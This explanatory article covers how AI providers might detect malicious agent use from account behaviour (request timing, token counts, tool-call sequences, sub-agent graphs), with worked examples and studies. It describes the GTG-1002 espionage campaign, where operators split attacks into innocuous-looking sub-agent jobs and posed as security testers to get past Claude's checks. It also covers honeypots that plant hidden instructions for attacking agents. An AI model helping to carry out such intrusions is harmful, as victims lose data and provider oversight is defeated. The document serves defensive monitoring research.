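# Detecting malicious use of AI agents from account behaviour rather than prompt content

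## What a provider can see without reading prompts

For a provider of AI models, behavioural misuse detection means identifying harmful accounts by how they use a model rather than by what they write to it. The provider can look at when requests arrive, how many run at once, which tools the model calls and which accounts seem to act together. Banks look for money laundering and advertising networks look for fake clicks in much the same way. The problem became pressing for AI companies in September 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a group using its service to break into companies and government agencies. The AI carried out most of the operation, and the individual tasks looked innocent.

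Whether behaviour alone could expose such a group depends first on what a company like Anthropic has in its records besides the text.

### Agents, tools and accounts

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. Some customers type into a chat window, and others connect their own software through an API, an interface for programs. The software sends the model a text (the prompt) and gets a text back (the response). Each exchange of prompt and response is one request.

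On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent usually keeps a memory, plans several steps ahead and needs little human help. Most of the actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a program, a query or some other outside function. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that saves developers from building a separate connection to every database or service. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. The call graph records which agents and tools ran, what called them and in what order. In a setup like this, software rather than a person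 writes most of the prompts.

What a provider can see depends on where the agent's tools run. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a guide to what the company stores, lists the tool Claude uses to run shell commands as one that runs in the customer's own environment. When an agent scans a network with this tool, Anthropic sees only the text of the model's command and of the output that the customer's software sends back in the next request, not the scan itself.

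An account is the login, API key or organisation to which a provider attributes requests, and it often does not correspond to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account that turned out to belong to a proxy reseller, a service that passes its customers' requests to a provider through accounts it controls. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour on the part that worried investigators, a grant application for research on live poxviruses. In another case, a lone hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners. A detector that flagged those owners' accounts would have correctly identified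 malicious activity but attributed it to the wrong people.

### Six levels of data

A provider's records fall into six levels, running from facts about the customer to the words themselves.

| Level | What it holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity and payment | Name, email address, organisation, billing details |
| 2. Network origin | IP address, and the proxy or hosting company behind it |
| 3. Time and size | When a request arrived, which model it went to, how much text went in and came out |
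| 4. Structure | Message roles, tool names, output templates, cache hits |
| 5. Content-derived features | Hashes, classifier scores and other values that a program computes from the text |
| 6. Text | Prompts, responses, the arguments and results of tool calls |

The first two levels exist before the customer has asked the model anything. OpenAI's data documentation classes account information, billing, usage statistics and support requests as "system data", which by definition contains no customer content. Businesses that build a product on a model can add more detail by sending a stable identifier for each of their own users. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, tells them to hash the user's email address or internal ID first. (A hash is a short string computed from a longer one. The same input always gives the same hash, and recovering the input from the hash is impractical.)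 These levels can reveal a lot without any prompts. The poxvirus reseller had signed up with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, and Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with an account farm that it had already banned.

The third level consists mostly of counts. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and software routinely logs how many are used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an industry logging standard, recommends that developers record the number of input tokens, output tokens and tokens read from a cache, but makes recording the chat history opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes it opt-in to record the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent. The standard covers developers' own logs and does not bind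 providers, but it is a decent guide to what engineers consider safe to record by default.

Level four is the first level at which some of the data can reveal what a request contains. Message roles are harmless because they only mark which parts of a request come from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. A cache hit means that the provider recently processed the same opening text and can reuse the work, so it shows that two requests begin alike but not what they contain. Tool names can reveal more, because a person or a program chooses them and they often describe what the tool does. A tool named after a password cracker reveals much more than one called "get_weather". In OpenTelemetry's sample record, the name "get_weather" appears inside the opt-in chat history, next to the argument "Paris".

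A customer can make the model's answer follow a schema, which is a fixed template with named fields and permitted values. OpenAI counts the schema as system data. Anthropic caches it for up to 24 hours after its last use, even for customers whose prompts it does not store. Anthropic also warns healthcare customers to keep patient information out of field names and permitted values, because cached schemas lack the protection that prompts get. This warning implies that a schema can carry content.

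The dispute over level five is about what counts as reading. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories or scores them, for instance for signs of hacking. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under agreements not to store a customer's inputs and outputs. This is reasonable from a privacy lawyer's point of view, since an employee who looks up the score cannot recover the text. But using the score is not quite a fair test of whether behaviour alone can reveal an attack, because a program had to process the whole text to produce it.

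Other features at this level fall between metadata and content. Zhang and colleagues propose logging hashes of retrieved documents, the number of tokens per character (unusual values can mean that someone has hidden characters in the text) and the distance between a query and ordinary queries, measured on numerical representations of their meaning. A provider can use the hashes only to check whether two texts are identical. The distance, although it is a number, depends on what the query means.

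The most useful place to draw the line is between levels four and five. Behavioural metadata is then data about requests that a detector can use without reading their text, including tool names but not tool arguments or results. Content-derived features are a separate class, whatever a company's documentation calls them. A rough test is whether a feature would change if the text were swapped for different text of the same length and layout, as a classifier score would and a token count would not. This distinction matters in practice because a detector built on stored scores inherits the blind spots of the classifier that produced them. If an attacker can word a task so that the classifier rates it as harmless, the detector will be working from a misleading score.

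### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the September 2025 intrusions to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them, but does not say how many.

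The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a set of MCP tools. After a human operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing a password, moving to the next machine or extracting data. Each job, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. The framework tracked the attack's progress and combined results from many sessions, so a sub-agent could do its part without the larger plan appearing in its input.

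Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), puts the number of human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from the full account, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and getting into the network, and human review took two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, creating a hidden account and sorting the stolen records by intelligence value, and human review took five to twenty minutes.

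At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. The announcement originally said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day. A detection threshold based on the original figure would have been hundreds of times too high. The model also received far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

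These behaviours are good evidence that a machine was running the operation, but much weaker evidence that the operation was a crime. An agent working on its owner's large codebase may also run for hours, start sub-agents, send several requests a second and read far more than it writes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told VentureBeat that it was "like watching a machine pretending to be human", but automated use is normal on an API. Tool names would not have distinguished the operation from legitimate security testing either, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, the same network scanners and password crackers that companies pay testers to use on their systems.

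The incriminating facts were instead actions such as scanning a target's address ranges, pulling certificates out of configuration files, logging in with harvested credentials and creating a backdoor account. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists these in its entry for the campaign, which is based on Anthropic's description of it. A provider learns of such actions from the arguments and results of tool calls, which belong to level six.

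Anthropic's only explanation of how it detected the group is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". That could mean volume, duration, or many weak classifier hits that together crossed a limit, and the company does not state which signal fired first. Klein's remark that "only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge" is also ambiguous, since one can aggregate texts as well as timestamps. Anthropic then improved its cyber-focused classifiers, which read content. It also began prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks, but does not describe those systems' inputs. On this evidence, persistence mattered, but it is unclear whether metadata without text would have been enough.

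By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the operating model used in this case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, helped by free attack frameworks that anyone can download.

### Why look at metadata at all

Even if the incriminating facts are in the text, a provider has reason to look elsewhere because a harmful task can be split into parts. AI companies give this reason most often. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it is "not sufficient". OpenAI makes the same point in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and concedes that its existing checks for customers whose text is not stored assess each interaction separately.

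In a fraud case from Anthropic's September 2026 collection, a studio ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played the part of real people, with about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any exchange, because the lie was in the advertising, which described the service as fully human.

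However, both companies responded with measures that rely on reading text. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company requires prompts and responses for its strongest models to be stored for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions and passes only the category and severity of an alert to OpenAI, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls or under the customer's encryption keys. Split tasks are a reason to check activity over a longer period, which a provider can do with either text or metadata. Metadata costs little to keep because the records are small and a provider needs many of them for billing anyway.

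Metadata matters more when a provider has no stored text to review. Under zero data retention, which is available to approved business customers, a provider does not store prompts or responses once it has answered. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not sell access. The platform routed its traffic through American infrastructure to get around the regional block and used a zero-retention service to hide content. The first lead still came from a content classifier, which blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic's live classifiers keep working under zero retention, but it cannot reread earlier requests in light of later ones, so a retrospective investigation may have to rely mostly on account, network and timing records.

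Traffic volume also limits how closely a provider can read prompts. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, which was harvesting Claude's answers to train its own models. At its height, the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 35 every second, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A small classifier can keep up with that rate, but a careful second reading by a large model or a human analyst is much harder to provide, so the provider has to choose which accounts get one. Neither company publishes what such a reading would cost. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy networks. This is the clearest statement of a working behavioural detector in its September 2026 collection, but it concerns resold access and does not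 show that the same signals can find an intrusion.

Watching traffic for abnormal behaviour can also help a provider detect the theft of a customer's credentials, which Anthropic notes is hard to do otherwise. The provider can compare the account's current activity with its past activity, and a sudden change in hours, volume or tools can be suspicious even when every prompt would pass inspection.

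Each of these uses depends on error rates, which are described with four standard terms. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are malicious. The detection rate is the share of malicious accounts that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and when the base rate is very low, precision can be very low even if the false-positive rate is tiny. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 includes none of these four figures. The detection rate would be hard to calculate anyway, because nobody has a list of the campaigns that went unnoticed.

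## Request timing, volume and parallel sessions

The time and size of each request are behavioural data that contain no prompt content. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) describes Microsoft's records for its office agents, which contain a timestamp, the model's identity and three token counts (input, cached input and output) for each call to a model. A provider could detect an intrusion from timing alone only if the intrusion differed from ordinary work in numbers like these.

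### From timestamps to features

A detector first computes the time gaps between an account's consecutive requests. The request rate is roughly one divided by the mean gap. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, measures how irregular the gaps are. It is zero for evenly spaced requests, about one for requests that arrive at random at a steady average rate, and higher for bursts separated by long silences.

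The burstiness index, (s − m)/(s + m), where s is the standard deviation and m the mean of the gaps between requests, converts the coefficient of variation to a scale that runs from −1 for perfect regularity, through 0 for random arrivals, towards 1 for extreme bursts. It adds no information, but it stops a few very large values from dominating a model. Both measures depend on sample size. With only eight gaps the index cannot rise above about 0.45, so an account that has made ten requests should not be compared with one that has made ten thousand.

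Entropy measures how unpredictable the gaps between requests are. The detector sorts the gaps into bins, finds the share p of gaps in each bin, and adds up −p log₂ p over all the bins. The result is 0 bits if every gap lands in one bin and 2 bits if the gaps are spread equally over four. Plain entropy ignores the order of the gaps, so a program that strictly alternates between gaps of 10 and 50 seconds scores 1 bit, the same as a program that picks between them by tossing a coin. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next gap is once the previous ones are known, so the alternating program scores 0.

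Here are three invented accounts with nine requests each, in seconds from the first request:

- Person in a chat window: 0, 20, 65, 95, 695, 720, 810, 825, 1200
- Scheduled job: 0, 300, 601, 900, 1200, 1500, 1802, 2100, 2400
- Coding agent: 0, 8, 14, 23, 30, 92, 100, 105, 112

The person leaves the desk twice, and the agent stops once for about a minute while software tests run. The entropy row uses four bins: under 10 seconds, 10 to 29, 30 to 99, and 100 or more.

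| Feature | Person | Scheduled job | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Mean gap | 150 s | 300 s | 14 s |
| Median gap | 37.5 s | 300 s | 7.5 s |
| Standard deviation | 204 s | 1.1 s | 18.2 s |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.36 | 0.004 | 1.30 |
| Burstiness index | 0.15 | −0.99 | 0.13 |
| Entropy of gaps | 1.56 bits | 0 bits | 0.54 bits |

The scheduled job is easy to spot. The person and the agent have almost the same coefficient of variation and burstiness because both measures ignore scale. A one-minute test run among eight-second steps has much the same effect on them as a ten-minute break among half-minute messages. The entropy values differ, but they depend on how the gaps are binned. With edges at 6, 8 and 10 seconds, the agent would score 1.81 bits and the person 0. The remaining difference between the person and the agent is the length of the gaps.

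The delay between a response and the next request is an even better measure, because it excludes the time the model spent generating the response. If every response in the example took four seconds, the agent's median delay would be 3.5 seconds and the person's would be 33.5 seconds. The delay means very little for a scheduled job, because the schedule determines when the next request is sent.

A detector measures parallel work by adding one to a count whenever a request starts, subtracting one whenever a response ends, and recording the highest count. The average number of requests in progress equals the request rate times the average duration, so an account that sends three requests a second, each lasting ten seconds, has about thirty running at once.

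Parallel sessions are harder to count because an API request usually carries a copy of the conversation so far but no session label. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company has "no reliable way" to group independent API requests into sessions, although it can do so for Claude Code, its own product. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, had the same problem with coding agents on Alibaba's Bailian platform and reconstructed the sessions offline. To route live traffic, they instead use cache hits and the number of earlier messages in a request, both of which are behavioural metadata. They designed this method to balance load between machines. To count an attacker's sessions, a detector would need it to work on proxied and deliberately confusing traffic too.

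A detector can measure an account's daily rhythm by counting requests by hour of the day and taking the entropy of the counts. An account that spreads its work evenly over an eight-hour day scores 3 bits, and one that works evenly around the clock scores about 4.6. A company with offices on three continents can get close to 4.6 without any automation.

A threshold on the ratio of input to output tokens is only meaningful if we know whether it counts cached input. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 43 developers. The sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio of about 294 to 1. Most of the input was conversation history that the agent sent again at every step and the provider had already cached. Without the cached tokens, the ratio falls to about 12.5 to 1.

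### Telling people from programs

The idea of detecting programs by their timing is much older than AI agents. In *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues recorded 1,440 hours of Yahoo! chat in 2007, labelled the users by hand and tested whether they could identify the spam bots by entropy. They classified 100 messages at a time and set the cutoff so that about 1 percent of human samples would fall below it.

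A test based on the entropy of the gaps between messages detected all 172 samples from bots that posted on a fixed timer, all 177 from bots on a random timer and all 40 from bots that replayed other people's phrases. It wrongly flagged 7 of 1,713 human samples (0.4 percent). The bots on random timers were still detectable because their programmers had chosen a few fixed delays or a narrow range, such as 45 to 125 seconds, whereas human gaps have a heavy tail, with many short pauses and a few very long ones.

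The method failed on responder bots, which posted when somebody else's message contained a trigger phrase, so their timing resembled that of the people they answered. Plain entropy of the gaps between messages detected 1 of 30 samples. Conditional entropy, corrected because long sequences rarely repeat in a small sample, detected 4. The corrected measure detected all 30 when applied to message size.

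A modern agent's timing is more like a responder bot's than a timer's. The agent waits for a tool to finish before sending its next request, and in Zhu and colleagues' data tools took anything from milliseconds to hours. Irregular gaps between requests are therefore weak evidence of a person. Many accounts also mix human and automated activity. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, which applied an entropy test and other measures to more than 500,000 accounts, put such accounts in a third category, "cyborg". A developer who types an instruction and then leaves an agent to work on it would fit this category quite well.

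Speed better distinguishes human input from automated tool calls. In TraceLab, the median wait for a human message was 1.4 minutes, against 0.3 seconds for a tool call, and nine in ten tool calls finished within 13.6 seconds. A 15-second cutoff would therefore put more than 90 percent of tool calls on one side and more than half of human waits on the other. That is a strong separation for a single gap, and a detector can combine hundreds of them. The separation is weaker when tools pause to ask the user a question or get permission, because the tool call's time then includes a human delay. The median session also contained only one human request, which leaves no human wait to measure. TraceLab covers developers recording their own research work, a narrow sample of what people do with agents.

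In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tried using response times to identify AI agents among real attackers. They ran a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that records whoever breaks in, on ten internet addresses and hid instructions to AI models in its welcome message, command outputs and files. An ordinary attack script would ignore an instruction such as "return this command", but a language model might follow it. A human might follow it too, so the researchers then checked how quickly the attacker responded. Their own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type.

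In about three months, the honeypot logged 8,130,731 interaction attempts and 8 potential AI agents. One session followed the hidden instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought this was probably a person playing along. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Timing therefore helped to rule out humans, but only the hidden instruction separated AI agents from simple scripts. Eight potential agents are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody knows how many agents ignored the instruction.

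Two years later, Reworr and new collaborators built honeypot services that reveal which software an attacking agent runs on (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026, *Say Shibboleth*). This software, which they call the "harness", supplies the model's tools and controls its loop. One probe holds a request open to see when the harness times out, and others check whether it runs tool calls one at a time or in parallel and how it masks secrets. Fixed rules based on such probes identified the correct harness, out of four, in 92 percent of runs. Separately, the researchers combined the agents' own declarations with their writing style to identify the model, out of 15, about 90 percent of the time.

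This is a big advance on the 1.7-second rule, since timing can now help identify which program is at work, not only that one is. But it still does not show that the program is criminal. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw, one of the harnesses Pasquini and colleagues give as an example, in its benchmark as a typical agent for office work. The honeypot also has an advantage over a provider, because nobody has a legitimate reason to break into it and so every visitor is already suspect.

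### What ordinary automation looks like

A provider has to find an intruder among customers who also run software all day. Older public records of AI traffic are not much help. BurstGPT, a widely used one, describes how requests arrive and how long they are, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it mainly captures human chat and short exchanges. Better baselines come from studies of agents published in 2026. Engineers did nearly all of these studies to help run data centres more efficiently, and none labels its accounts as honest or malicious, so "ordinary" in this section means unsorted traffic that is presumably almost all legitimate.

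The most detailed study is *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. It analyses 11.7 million requests in 1.42 million tasks, collected over two weeks on a general-purpose agent platform. The median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.29 seconds inside an agent's loop and 16.95 seconds after a user message. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens, so requests with hundreds of times more input than output are normal on this platform.

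Automated triggers, with no user involved, started 35.8 percent of the tasks. User-started tasks followed the working day, while automated tasks were spread much more evenly over 24 hours. Many automated tasks repeated the same job, and 88.3 percent of all recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically recurred at least every half hour. A rule that flags accounts for round-the-clock activity would therefore catch a large part of this platform's normal use.

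Most of these automated tasks were short, though. Their median duration was 7.6 seconds, and only 1 percent lasted longer than 5.1 minutes. User-started tasks ran longer, with 1 percent exceeding 24.5 minutes. Long tasks at night are therefore rarer than night-time traffic in general, and a detector that combines duration with time of day would do better than one that uses either alone. It would still have many tasks to examine, since 1 percent of the user-started tasks is about 9,000 in a two-week sample from one platform.

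Software testing can also start agent sessions automatically. The code-hosting site GitHub offers a cloud agent that can begin work without anyone typing a prompt. In the logs analysed in *AgentLogs* (2026), failed runs of automated workflows started 1.9 percent of sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3 percent. These shares are small, but the total volume of agent activity is large. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sampled GitHub Copilot traffic in June 2026 and counted 761 million model calls from 3.2 million users, an average of more than 50 calls per session.

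How long agents run without human input depends heavily on the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. A customer's traffic can therefore look increasingly automated just because the customer has learned to trust the tool. In a later analysis, Anthropic (2026) found that the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt, while the same job in its chat products takes 13 rounds of conversation.

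Heavy users go far beyond these figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns on an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. The count excludes batch scripts. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes experiments in which five AI agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before finishing a first draft of a research paper. When an agent hit a usage limit, another agent restarted it with a fixed message. The human only set the API key and opened the terminal.

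Long gaps between requests are as ambiguous as constant activity. Chang and colleagues found that agent sessions in production often sit idle for minutes to hours between steps while keeping their place in a task. A gap could mean that a person has gone to lunch, that a program is waiting for a result, or that an intruder is reading stolen files.

Parallel work looks like the most promising feature in these data. When one request on the Ant platform led to several separate follow-ups, only 0.225 percent of the pairs of follow-ups ran at the same time, and most came more than ten seconds apart. An agent that ran many branches at once would stand out. But this figure describes branches within a single session, and a provider usually monitors an account, which may contain many sessions and people. The OpenAI employees would look highly parallel at the account level even if each of their agents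 did one thing at a time.

### GTG-1002 against the baseline

Anthropic has not published timestamps for the GTG-1002 intrusions, so outsiders cannot run a proper test, but its published figures allow a rough comparison. If "several operations per second" means three, that is about 25 ordinary agent loops running together at the Ant platform's pace of one request every 8.29 seconds. That rate would be unusual for one person with a personal subscription but normal for a software company with 25 developers at work, so a fixed limit on requests per second would mostly separate large customers from small ones.

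The length of the attack is hard to compare with ordinary use. Single phases kept Claude working for hours, well beyond the 99.9th percentile for a Claude Code turn, but a phase could include many short turns by separate sub-agents. Even if the two figures were comparable, exceeding that percentile would be weak evidence of misuse, because ten million turns would include ten thousand above it, disproportionately from the provider's most enthusiastic customers.

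The pauses are also weak evidence of malicious use. In TraceLab, which covers 43 developers writing research software, half of the human waits exceeded 1.4 minutes and a tenth exceeded 20.6 minutes. The attackers' reviews took twenty minutes at most, well within that range. The imbalance between data read and text written proves little either, because the same developers' records show a ratio of 294 to 1.

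Security companies have run into the same overlap on their customers' computers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a Codex agent's legitimate attempt to download the Python installer in June 2026. A security rule blocked the download tool the agent had chosen. The agent tried again one second later, made several more attempts ten minutes after that, and then switched to a different tool within three seconds. Sophos notes that such quick changes of approach used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

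The overlap is so large because the gaps between an agent's requests depend on the speed of the model and tools and on the harness's scheduling, none of which changes with the purpose of the work. A penetration tester hired by a company and a thief targeting the same company could run the same framework against the same server and leave nearly identical timestamps. Timing can be good evidence that software is sending the requests, but it gives very little evidence of what the software is for. Evidence of automation is most useful when it contradicts something else the provider knows about the account, such as that it has behaved like one person in a chat window for a year.

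Access to the text does not always settle that question either. Anthropic used Claude to score the risk of nearly a million tool calls from its public API, given the full context of each call. The riskiest groups included actions that would plant a backdoor to steal API keys. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, but it could not tell from its side of the connection whether they were real.

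## Tool-call sequences, sub-agent trees and machine-written prompts

Two agents that send requests at the same pace can do different work. One might read files, edit them and run tests, while the other scans a network, logs in to a server and copies a database. If these differences show up in the order of the tool calls, or in how agents divide the work, a provider might notice them without reading any text.

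### From a session to a graph

A detector first turns the session into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). *SentinelAgent* (2025), a framework for finding anomalies in multi-agent systems, uses agents and tools as the nodes and the messages and calls between them as the edges. It starts with every interaction the system's design allows, then records the ones that happen. The system's developer knows that design, but a provider would have to infer it from the account's earlier traffic.

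Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, makes each tool call a separate node, which preserves the order of the calls. One kind of edge joins each call to the next. Another shows data flow by joining two calls if part of the earlier response appears in the later call's arguments, as when an agent reads a password and then logs in with it. A provider can draw the first kind from metadata but needs the text to draw the second. *GRADE* (2026) points out that ordinary execution logs have the same gap, since they record which agent acted and how control moved, but not which earlier results an agent relied on.

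A provider may not have a complete record of which agent started which. It sees the tool call when a lead agent starts sub-agents that way, but if the customer's own script starts them, the provider receives several separate conversations and has to work out that they belong together.

Here is an invented session. A lead agent reads a list of three servers, starts one sub-agent for each server, and finally edits a report. Every sub-agent makes the same five calls in the same order: run, run, read, run, fetch. ("Run" executes a shell command and "fetch" downloads a web page.)

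The depth of the graph is the number of agents on its longest chain of command, here two. Fan-out is the number of sub-agents that one agent starts, here three. A repeated subsequence is a series of calls that occurs more than once. The five-call series occurs three times and covers 15 of the session's 17 calls, not counting the calls that start sub-agents. A transition probability is the share of cases in which one tool comes straight after another. In this session, nine run calls have another call after them, and three of those next calls are fetches, so the probability of going from run to fetch is one third.

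A Markov model scores a session by its transitions, on the assumption that the next call depends only on the current one. Suppose a provider has learned these probabilities from ordinary coding sessions:

| Current call | Next: read | Next: edit | Next: run | Next: fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Edit | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Run | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Fetch | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

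The surprise of a transition with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a transition with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 scores 3 bits. Each sub-agent's four transitions score 3, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for a total of 11 and an average of 2.75. Ordinary coding averages 1.75 bits per transition in this model, and only about 2 percent of ordinary five-call sequences would score 11 bits or more.

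The three sub-agents together score 33 bits, but their choices were not independent because all three were following the same instruction. If the choices had been independent, ordinary coding would produce a total this high about once in 29,000 tries. With fifty sub-agents, the same calculation would make the session look practically impossible, even though it would still reflect a single unusual decision by the person or program that wrote the instruction. A detector that treats sub-agents as independent will overestimate how unusual every large batch job is.

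The detector also has to track each agent's calls separately, because calls from parallel sub-agents arrive mixed together. A model that scored them in order of arrival would score transitions that no agent made.

A high score means the session is unlike coding. The sequence of tool names would be the same whether the three sub-agents were checking if the servers had enough disk space or searching them for passwords.

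### System calls and provenance graphs

The idea of judging a program by the order of its actions goes back to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996). The researchers recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. Their method slides a short window along a trace of normal behaviour and records which calls come one place after each call, two places after it and so on. It then counts the pairs in a new trace that are missing from the normal record. In their worked example, changing one call in a trace of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 percent. They ignored the calls' parameters, much as a provider would if it used tool names without arguments. When a program split into two processes, they traced each one separately.

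Most of the tests used sendmail, a mail program. The researchers wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record, because sendmail's behaviour is very repetitive. With a window of six calls, other common programs mismatched the sendmail record on roughly 5 to 32 percent of pairs, and successful attacks on sendmail mismatched it on 0.3 to 4.2 percent.

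A harmless fault, in which two accounts endlessly forwarded mail to each other, scored 1.8 percent, higher than some of the attacks. An analyst working down a list ranked by mismatches would have reached this fault before those attacks. The experiment also gives no false-positive rate, because the researchers kept adding normal messages to the record until none caused a mismatch. They had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use.

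The method works because a program's code is mostly fixed, so an attack that takes over the program tends to push it off its usual paths. An agent's model chooses each step instead of following fixed code, but its choices are still fairly regular. *AutoTool* (2025) analysed 6,014 tool calls from 322 runs of an agent in a simulated science environment and found that the previous call helped to predict the next one, and that the call before that helped further. A Markov model is therefore a reasonable starting point, as Forrest and colleagues suggested for system calls.

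However, normal behaviour depends heavily on the model. *AutoSpec* (2026), a study of agents that write formally verified software, used a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved phases of work from the visible calls. Reading phases took up 16 percent of the calls by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 26 percent of those by the older Opus 4.5 and 53 percent of those by GLM 5.3. A provider that learned its baseline on one release could therefore see thousands of customers classed as abnormal on the day they upgraded to the next. Rare transitions can also be accidental. *IDE-Bench* (2026) tabulated the transitions of coding agents built on 15 models and found that many of the rarest came from seldom-used tools or from failures that garbled a tool call.

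A bigger problem for a provider is that attacking is the normal job of a malicious customer's agent. Forrest's method is designed to detect a program that has stopped doing its normal job, and the researchers expected it to miss an intruder who simply used someone else's account. If a malicious customer's account has been used for attacks since its first day, its history contains no legitimate behaviour to compare them with.

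Provenance-based intrusion detection replaces the single sequence with a graph of processes, files and network connections, linked by cause and effect. According to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), these causal links give a detector context that models of plain log sequences lack. If one program downloads a file and another opens it an hour later, the graph connects the two events through the file, however many unrelated events came between them.

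Detectors that use this richer record still mistake varied but normal activity for attacks. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on computers belonging to users of two commercial security services. On a machine that was not under attack but whose activity changed daily, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23 percent. One of the false alarms came from a user downloading many images during an online meeting.

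The same researchers studied a machine that an attacker had entered before anyone installed a detector, so the "normal" training data already contained the attack. They scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. Four detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.54. The fifth, Nodlink, scored 0.94, partly because the attack was still rare in the training data. But Nodlink relies on the wording of command lines, and a provider's equivalent would be the arguments of tool calls.

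### Anomaly detection on agents

Most recent research on agents' call graphs is about protecting an agent from outsiders who manipulate it. Catching a customer who built the agent to do harm is a different problem, but the research still indicates how much information the graph holds.

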